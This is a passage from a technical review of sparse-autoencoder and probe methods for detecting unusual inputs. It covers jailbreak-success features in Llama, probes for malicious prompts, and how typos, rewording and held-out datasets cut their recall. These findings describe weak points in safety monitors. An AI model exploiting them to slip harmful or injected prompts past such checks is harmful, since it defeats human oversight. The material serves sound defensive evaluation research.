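| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

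The energy score does best at both levels, though its lead over the Mahalanobis distance is modest. Under the milder shift, at the 20% level, it was nearly uncorrelated with entropy (0.09) and the Mahalanobis distance (−0.07), which Suresh and colleagues present as evidence that it captures something different. But at 80%, the correlations rose to 0.43 and 0.66.

Dictionaries trained from three other random seeds gave nearly identical results, although the features themselves depend on the seed. When 80% of words had typos, the network's eight layers also largely flagged the same texts as unusual. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.87 and 0.98.

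Some evidence also suggests that the score reflects what the network has yet to learn, and not just gaps in the dictionary. The team sorted texts with typos in 80% of words into ten groups by score and fine-tuned the network on each group separately. Training on the highest-energy group gave a final loss 2.9% lower than training on the lowest-energy group. The same comparison gave a difference of 1.6% for Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% for entropy.

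The evidence from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, is weaker. The mean energy rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of their words, but the two distributions overlapped more than in the small model. The team gives no AUROC. Llama's dictionary was trained on chatbot conversations, so even the clean stories were out of distribution for it.

All of these figures are averages over the tokens in each text, so a short unusual passage could be diluted in a long document. This happened with the probes that averaged token scores.

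### Successful jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 9,938 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Another language model judged that 4,571 of them had succeeded. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Such a difference was to be expected, because the team selected these features for their correlation with success.

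Successful jailbreak prompts also activated more features in total than failed ones, and this comparison is more informative because it involves no selection. The association is too weak for a reliable detector. A classifier based on the number of extra features was right 67.8% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right 54%. Every prompt in the test was an attempted jailbreak, so the results don't show whether successful ones stand out from ordinary requests.

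### Detectors for images

The idea that unfamiliar images need denser codes is older than the current work on SAEs. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists a family of anomaly detectors that use sparse representation. These detectors are based on the premise that a dictionary learned from normal images can rebuild another normal image from a few atoms but needs many for an abnormal one.

Recent image detectors instead use TopK dictionaries. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *Sparsity as a Key* that an L1-trained dictionary may respond to a new kind of image with many weak features, which would obscure the difference from familiar images. Suresh and colleagues' energy score relies on that same response. Because a TopK dictionary fixes the number of active features, a detector that uses one has to examine which features are active and in what proportions.

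Oh and colleagues train their dictionary on the activations that a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, uses to summarise each image. For each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset, they record the mean strength of every feature and keep the 15% of features with the highest means. They then rescale the class's mean strengths to sum to 1, giving a profile Q, and do the same for a new image, giving P. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the profile of the class that the network predicts,

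Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

If a class has two features with a profile of (0.8, 0.2), an image with feature strengths (3, 3) is rescaled to P = (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.22. Images with strengths (4, 1) and (8, 2) both score 0, because rescaling discards the overall strength. This choice is surprising, since the team also found that unusual images activate the predicted class's features more weakly than ordinary ones do.

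Karmacharya and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between an image's feature strengths and the mean strengths for its predicted class, and average the result over several layers. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) use the dictionary only to choose directions. For each class, they take the 16 features with the highest mean strength and calculate the Mahalanobis distance within the subspace spanned by those features' directions. They standardise this distance, multiply it by 0.5, and add it to the standardised score of an existing detector.

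All three papers test ViT-B/16 on the same five collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes, and the table gives averages over them. FPR95 is the share of unusual images that a detector accepts as ordinary when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.876 | 43.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to equal length | 0.879 | 41.2% |
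| Oh and colleagues | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| Shin and Kim, added to relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.880 | 42.0% |

Oh and colleagues' method had the lowest FPR95 in their own comparison, but they did not include the version of the Mahalanobis distance that rescales activations, which does about as well without a dictionary. On another network, Swin-T, their method's AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.884 for the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to a class.

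Karmacharya and colleagues report a larger advantage, with an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.894 for the best baseline. Their average covers eight datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. On the five standard datasets, the margin over the relative Mahalanobis distance is about 0.014, and most of it comes from a dataset of textures. With a ResNet-50 network, their method averages 0.840 on those five, slightly below the 0.843 from using the classifier's largest raw output as the score.

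The method also works partly because it uses several layers. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while other collections stood out most in the last one. A detector based on the nearest training examples also improved when given intermediate layers, as either raw activations or SAE features.

Shin and Kim focus on unfamiliar classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, which are the hardest to detect. Adding their distance improved AUROC on these images for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tested. They also varied how they chose the subspace to test whether the dictionary mattered. The table gives AUROC on the same kind of images.

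| Subspace for the added distance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.789 |
| Random directions | 0.796 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| Random SAE features | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.780 |
| The class's most active SAE features | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| The class's principal components | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.814 |

The directions must suit the class, but they don't have to come from an SAE. Principal components did slightly better on two of the three networks, although the SAE was more consistent across all seven.

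Shin and Kim avoid comparing sets of active features directly because the sets vary so much within a class. In their dictionary, each image activates up to 32 features, and two images of the same class typically share only about five. Oh and colleagues average their class profiles over many images, so the profiles can be stable even when single images differ this much.

### Why a low score is no certificate

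Earlier examples showed that reconstruction error can be zero far from the training data, or low because the SAE used the wrong features. Even an accurate reconstruction from the right features doesn't show that a probe works on the input.

For the probe that relied on formatting, suppose a dictionary has one feature for each sign of the concept and one for each sign of the formatting. It rebuilds (1, −3) exactly, so the error term is zero. Each feature was active on half of the training examples, so its weight in the energy score is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The energy is therefore zero, even though the probe confidently misclassifies this input. The energy score adds up features one at a time, so it can't detect a new combination of familiar features. The Mahalanobis distance does detect it, because the covariance matrix records which coordinates vary together.

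Shin and Kim give a related reason why unfamiliar images can look ordinary. Images from classes similar to the training classes activate the features of the network's predicted class much as ordinary images do, while images from very different classes largely fail to activate them. Scores based on general atypicality therefore detect the very different images but miss many of the similar ones.

Their own score has a different weakness because it discards everything outside the 16-dimensional subspace, and much of an unfamiliar image's activation may lie outside it. Used alone on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the score had an AUROC of only 0.74–0.78 for textures, compared with about 0.89 for a collection of plant and animal photographs.

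A high score can still be a useful warning that feature labels may not fit the input. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of an image's most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted ordinary images more often than unusual ones, especially in later layers. The team compared groups of images, so it isn't known whether the labels fit worst on the individual images with the highest scores.

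### How many alarms are right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unusual, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. It raises 80 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so 80 of 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector would have to flag only about 0.8% of ordinary inputs.

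FPR95 is measured with the threshold set so that a detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs. At that threshold, Oh and colleagues' detector misses 82% of the images in SSB-hard, the most difficult of the five collections. If such images made up 1% of all inputs and the rest were ordinary, about 3% of the flagged inputs would be unusual.

The base rate also affects the choice of threshold. Suresh and colleagues tested thresholds set at various numbers of standard deviations above the mean energy of clean text, using texts with typos in 80% of their words. The last column of the table shows what their results would mean if one text in 100 were misspelled.

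| Threshold above the mean | Misspelled texts caught | Clean texts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 100% | 14.8% | 6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 99.8% | 2.3% | 30% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 98.2% | 0.9% | 52% |
| 3 standard deviations | 88.6% | 0.2% | 82% |

The threshold of 2 standard deviations has the highest accuracy when half of the texts are misspelled. When only 1% are misspelled, raising the threshold to 3 misses another 11% of the misspelled texts but removes more than 90% of false alarms. This works because the misspelled texts have typos in 80% of their words, which makes them easy to detect. A threshold of 3 would miss far more texts if the shift were milder.

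Requiring two scores to agree can also reduce false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of unusual inputs and flag 5% of ordinary ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag an input would catch 64% of unusual inputs and flag only 0.25% of ordinary ones. If 1% of inputs are unusual, about 72% of these joint alarms would be correct. The improvement is smaller if the two scores tend to flag the same ordinary inputs.

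## Designing a test of generalisation

To measure the error rate of a probe or an SAE on a new kind of data, researchers need a test set that differs from the training data in a known way. They also need to be able to tell which component caused the errors. A warning score can flag a single unusual input, but it doesn't give this error rate.

### Holding out whole sources

Most tests split examples at random, so each dataset contributes to both the training and the test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of linear probes trained to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. With random splits, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin trained it on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out, its AUROC was 0.912. For three models from the Gemma and Qwen families,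 AUROC was at least 0.998 with random splits and 0.829–0.920 with held-out datasets.

Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify them correctly just by recognising the dataset. This is easy to do, since a classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset from its SAE features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy also fell on mixed datasets when the probe had not trained on other prompts from them. On one that was half malicious, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

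Holding out one dataset is not enough if a similar one stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin held out both together. For a similar reason, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports no transfer result between two versions of a coding benchmark that share the same problems and differ only in prompt format. Heindrich and colleagues found that five variants of their prompt template made little difference to their answerability probes, but the same probes transferred unevenly to other datasets, so testing on several templates is a poor substitute for testing on data from several sources.

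Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes test texts that also appear in the training set. In cross-validation, it chooses SAE features separately for each training fold, because choosing them once on all the data would let the validation examples influence the choice.

Researchers need to choose thresholds, layers and random seeds on data from a source used for neither training nor testing. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation prompts that differed from both the training and the test prompts. They took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and for validation and testing from another, using only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Researchers with too few sources to reserve one for validation can set one aside for testing, then choose the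 settings by holding out each of the others in turn.

### Paired inputs and graded shifts

Two sources differ in many ways, so a held-out source can reveal a failure without showing what caused it. Pairing each input with an altered version isolates one change and makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 across inputs and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs. The difference between the two scores in a pair then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 10² × 0.1) = 4.5, compared with 14.1 for two unrelated inputs, so the test needs only a tenth as many inputs.

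To test probes that detect malicious prompts, *Latent Undertow* pairs clean prompts with misspelled ones. One kind of misspelling makes an average of 3.3 character edits, mostly near the end of the message. The other puts a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in recall (the share of malicious prompts caught) when the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Probe | A few edits, mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
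|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of the message | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Three edits degraded the linear probe at the end of the message more than typos in half the words did. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43–56 degrees, but the rotation fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. For a probe that reads a single token, the distance to the nearest typo can therefore matter more than the number of typos. Increasing a shift in steps shows where a failure begins, but the steps should vary one property at a time. *Legible Failures* tests three shifts separately before combining any of them.

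Altering a prompt is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. *Latent Undertow* used a language model to compare three chat models' responses to clean and altered prompts. It judged that the chat models had understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of pairs, but that the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. Most of the differences came from the heavier typos, which sometimes changed whether a model refused. Some of the probes' drop in performance on those prompts could therefore reflect a real change in how the network processed them.

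Both members of a pair must also be on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) fits monitors to the activations of a robot-control model on partly covered camera images, then applies them to shifted or recoloured images. The task, starting position and random seed are the same in both cases. This isolates the visual change, but the monitor is tested on situations that were also used to fit it. The paper therefore describes a stricter protocol, with separate starting positions for fitting and testing.

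### Metrics for probes

A probe's AUROC can barely change even when its recall drops seriously at the threshold where someone would use it. The few edits in *Latent Undertow* reduced the linear probe's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.9925, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of missed attacks rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. The part of the curve with false-alarm rates below 1% is 0.01 wide, so it contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that detected nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

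Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures ranking at the rate of interest, but it doesn't measure threshold drift. *Latent Undertow* resets the threshold for the altered prompts to keep false alarms at 1%, so recalibration can't recover the 12 points of lost recall. A full report would also give the misses and false alarms at the original threshold, since the difference between the two sets of figures is the effect of drift. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another, so no single value suited them all.

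Some datasets allow only a fixed-threshold test, because AUROC requires both positive and negative examples. Only 7 of the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* have both, so the mean AUROC of 0.918 given earlier for its attention probe covers just those seven. On one of the other 22, a set of harmless conversations involving software tools, the same probe flagged 97% of the prompts.

AUROC also depends on whether one averages it across datasets or pools the scores first. Suppose positives score 5 and negatives 3 in one dataset, while positives score 2 and negatives 0 in another. AUROC is 1 within each. Pooling the scores puts the positives at 2 below the negatives at 3, and AUROC falls to 0.75. In *Latent Undertow*, the neural-network probe had an AUROC of 0.844 averaged over the seven datasets but 0.747 when pooled. Each held-out dataset had its own probe, so part of that difference may come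 from the probes having different scales.

Comparisons between detectors need equal false-alarm rates. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2, a text classifier from Meta, caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. With its threshold raised to give the same 0.4% rate, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks. Setting a threshold for such low rates requires many harmless examples. With 300 of them, the three highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

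### Metrics for reconstructions

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can rise even when reconstruction error falls. Suppose an SAE has a mean squared error of 10 on ordinary activations with a variance of 100, and an error of 6 on shifted activations with a variance of 20. The FVU is 0.10 on the ordinary data and 0.30 on the shifted data, although the error is 40% lower on the shifted data. Shifted data often have a low variance because the inputs share a subject or template. Predicting the mean activation is then already quite accurate, and FVU measures the SAE's error relative to the error of that prediction.

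The choice of mean also affects the result. If the squared distance between the two datasets' means is 80, the shifted activations have an average squared distance of 20 + 80 = 100 from the ordinary mean. Dividing the error by 100 instead of 20 gives 0.06 instead of 0.30. The lower figure includes credit for reproducing what all the shifted inputs have in common. The higher one measures how well the SAE preserves the differences among them, which is more relevant for telling them apart by their features. Publishing the error, the variance and the distance between the means lets readers calculate either figure.

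A few large activations can also distort the FVU. Suppose the first token of every text has an activation at a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean, and every other token's is at 100. An SAE reconstructs the first token exactly but leaves a squared error of 30 on each of the others. The FVU is 29.7/199 = 0.15 for texts of 100 tokens and 30.0/109.9 = 0.27 for texts of 1,000 tokens, although no token is reconstructed any worse. Reporting the error separately for the largest activations would reveal the distortion.

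None of these measures shows whether the errors matter to the network. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this limit of explained variance. Its evaluation text also comes from the same educational web pages as its training text, so its results can't show how well the dictionaries work on shifted data. Running the loss test from the first section on shifted data, which means replacing the activation with its reconstruction, addresses both problems.

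The added loss is safer to compare than the percentage of loss recovered, as these invented figures show.

| Text | Untouched network | With reconstruction | With zeros | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Shifted | 4.0 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 98% |

The reconstruction does more damage on the shifted text, but the percentage improves because zeros do even more.

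An average over tokens can also hide damage to the few tokens that decide an answer. *Line of Sight* (2025), which trains SAEs on a model that reads text and images, therefore adds three question-answering benchmarks to the loss test and runs them with the reconstructions in place. The SAEs were trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, and the paper suggests that the change to complex multiple-choice questions probably affected the benchmark results.

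*FaithfulSAE* (2025) takes dictionaries trained on three corpora and tests them on five, including two that none of them was trained on. Testing across several corpora helps distinguish a weak dictionary, which adds a lot of loss on every corpus, from a difficult corpus, on which every dictionary adds a lot of loss.

### Controls that locate the fault

When a probe fails on shifted data, either the probe or the network may be at fault. Training a second dense probe on labelled shifted examples helps show which. Repeating this with the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations tests the dictionary, and writing new feature labels from the shifted corpus tests the original labels. The table lists the main patterns and what they imply.

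| Result on shifted data | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| The original dense probe fails, but one trained on shifted examples works | The probe's training data |
| Both dense probes fail | The network at that layer and token, or the test labels |
| A probe trained on shifted activations works, but one trained on their reconstructions fails | The dictionary |
| The original dictionary adds much more loss than one trained on the target text | The dictionary's training data |
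| Both dictionaries add a lot of loss | The dictionaries' size or design, or unusually complex text |
| A probe on a randomly initialised network does as well as one on the trained network | The test, which surface cues can solve |
| Old labels predict the features' activity poorly, but new ones predict it well | The labels |
| Old and new labels both predict it poorly | The features, which may have no simple description on this data |

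These inferences depend on how closely the two sides of each comparison match. The two dense probes should be trained on the same number of examples, and the two dictionaries should have the same size and sparsity. A probe trained on the shifted data may succeed by using a cue specific to that source, so it should also be tested on a second shifted source.

Performance can drop on new data for more than one reason at once. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the web-trained dictionary's added loss was 0.222 higher on chat than on web text. The chat-trained dictionary's added loss on chat was still 0.110 higher than the web-trained dictionary's on web text. About half of the rise remained with the right training data, which suggests that chat was harder for a dictionary of that size to reconstruct. If only the web-trained dictionary had been tested, the whole rise would have seemed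 to come from the mismatch between training and test data.

In the harmful-intent experiment by Smith and colleagues, the dense probe transferred almost perfectly but the probe on reconstructions did not, which suggests that the dictionary caused the failure. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data reduced the loss in AUROC by only about a fifth. Missing chat data may therefore be a small part of the problem, although longer fine-tuning might have helped more.

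A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the input. Alain and Bengio's digit classifier showed how useful such activations can be to a probe. Probing a random network as a control is most informative when done on both the original and the shifted data. If probes on the random and trained networks do equally well on the original data but only the trained network's probe transfers, training has given the network something that holds across the shift. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a related control for feature probes, which compares the selected features with 20 active features chosen at random.

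Changing one part of the probe can further narrow down the cause of a failure. In *Latent Undertow*, the few edits reduced the linear probe's recall by 12.0 points and that of a small neural network reading the same token by 12.5. Probes that read several tokens lost less than one point, so the linear probe's loss came from reading only that token rather than from being linear.

A test of labels should use the same scoring model and the same proportion of activating examples on both corpora. Otherwise, a label's score can change even if its accuracy doesn't. Smith and colleagues found their label scores hard to interpret because the scores depended so heavily on the dataset.

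### Finding the cause in the data

Once the controls suggest that the problem lies in the probe's training data, SAE features can help identify the faulty pattern. Smith and colleagues took the features whose mean strength differed most between the classes and looked at what activated them. This is how they found the question-mark cue, which occurred only in their harmless prompts. They doubt they would have noticed it from linear probes alone.

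The fault is in the text, so the dictionary doesn't have to come from the network under test. Researchers could use the public dictionaries for a small model to check a dataset before training probes on a larger model.

Dense probes can also reveal spurious cues. Kantamneni and colleagues had used SAE features to find such cues, including a full stop at the end of a passage, which was more common in ChatGPT's writing than in people's. Dense probes worked about as well when they ran them over general pre-training text and read the highest-scoring passages. General text helps because it separates cues that always occur together in the training set. For example, a probe that had learned to associate question marks with harmless prompts would rate questions on any subject as the most harmless text.

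A pattern among the strongest examples is only a hypothesis about what the probe detects, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found such patterns even for random directions. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected cue can test it. For example, if the probe scores harmful instructions as harmless when they are reworded as questions, it depends on the phrasing.

Fomin looks for suspicious features by removing datasets. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

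rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 without one particular dataset has a retention of 0.03, so its apparent value depends almost entirely on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Six of these were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked useful in a simpler check. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 gives 7 suspicious features, and raising it to 0.7 gives 28.

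Removing the 14 features changed the mean AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin also tried seven ways of correcting the problem without new data, such as reweighting the datasets or removing the directions that best identified them. These corrections changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Correcting the data, as Smith and colleagues did by normalising the formatting, removes a cue from every feature and direction at once.

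### Benchmarks

No widely used benchmark seems to test probes, reconstructions and feature labels on the same shifted data. SAEBench, a common test suite for dictionaries, covers many properties but few datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that SAEBench's original sparse-probing test uses five datasets and that some of its other tests use only two. The suite has since added a probing test based on a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which included eight tasks with shifted test sets.

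For malicious prompts, Fomin has published code that holds out each of his datasets in turn, and *Latent Undertow* applies the same protocol to 29 datasets. These collections are suitable for testing probes, but they contain no reference labels for SAE features.

Image research has more established test sets. Olson and colleagues used four shifted sets for classification, each with between 7,500 and 50,000 images, and OpenOOD for reconstruction. OpenOOD is a benchmark that separates images close in meaning to ImageNet's classes from more distant ones. But the "difficult photos" in the earlier table were selected because they mislead image classifiers, so low accuracy on them partly reflects how they were chosen.

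### Seeds and independent shifts

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This reduced weighted test error by a median of 0.003 across probe types, compared with the median seed. Probe type mattered much more, with median-seed errors ranging from 0.025 to 0.064. Another seed would often have done much better on the test set than the one they kept, so choosing seeds by test results would have exaggerated the probes' accuracy.

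They also resampled the seeds to estimate how often one type of probe would beat another if each had 100 attempts. The rolling attention probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Resampling seeds shows whether a ranking depends on luck in training, but it can't show whether the ranking would hold under a different distribution shift, because every comparison uses the same test sets.

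Adding prompts from the same datasets does little to reduce uncertainty about a probe's performance on a new dataset. Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 has a 95% confidence interval of only 0.911–0.915 because it rests on about 105,000 prompts, but that interval applies to new prompts from the same collection of datasets. For a new dataset, the variation between datasets matters more. In *Latent Undertow*, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.814 over seven held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.164. Treating the seven as a random sample gives a standard error of 0.164/√7 = 0.062 and a 95% interval for the mean of roughly 0.66 to 0.97.

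With only eight shifts, a method can win most comparisons by luck. If two methods are equally good and the shifts are independent, a given method will win at least six of the eight about 14% of the time, and at least seven about 4% of the time. Related shifts provide less evidence, since a method may fail on three translations of the same test set for the same reason.

Repeating a test on several networks checks whether the result varies between them. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, his probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B. The better input for the probe also differed between networks. Raw activations did better than SAE features on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838, but SAE features did better on Gemma 3 27B, with an accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3%.
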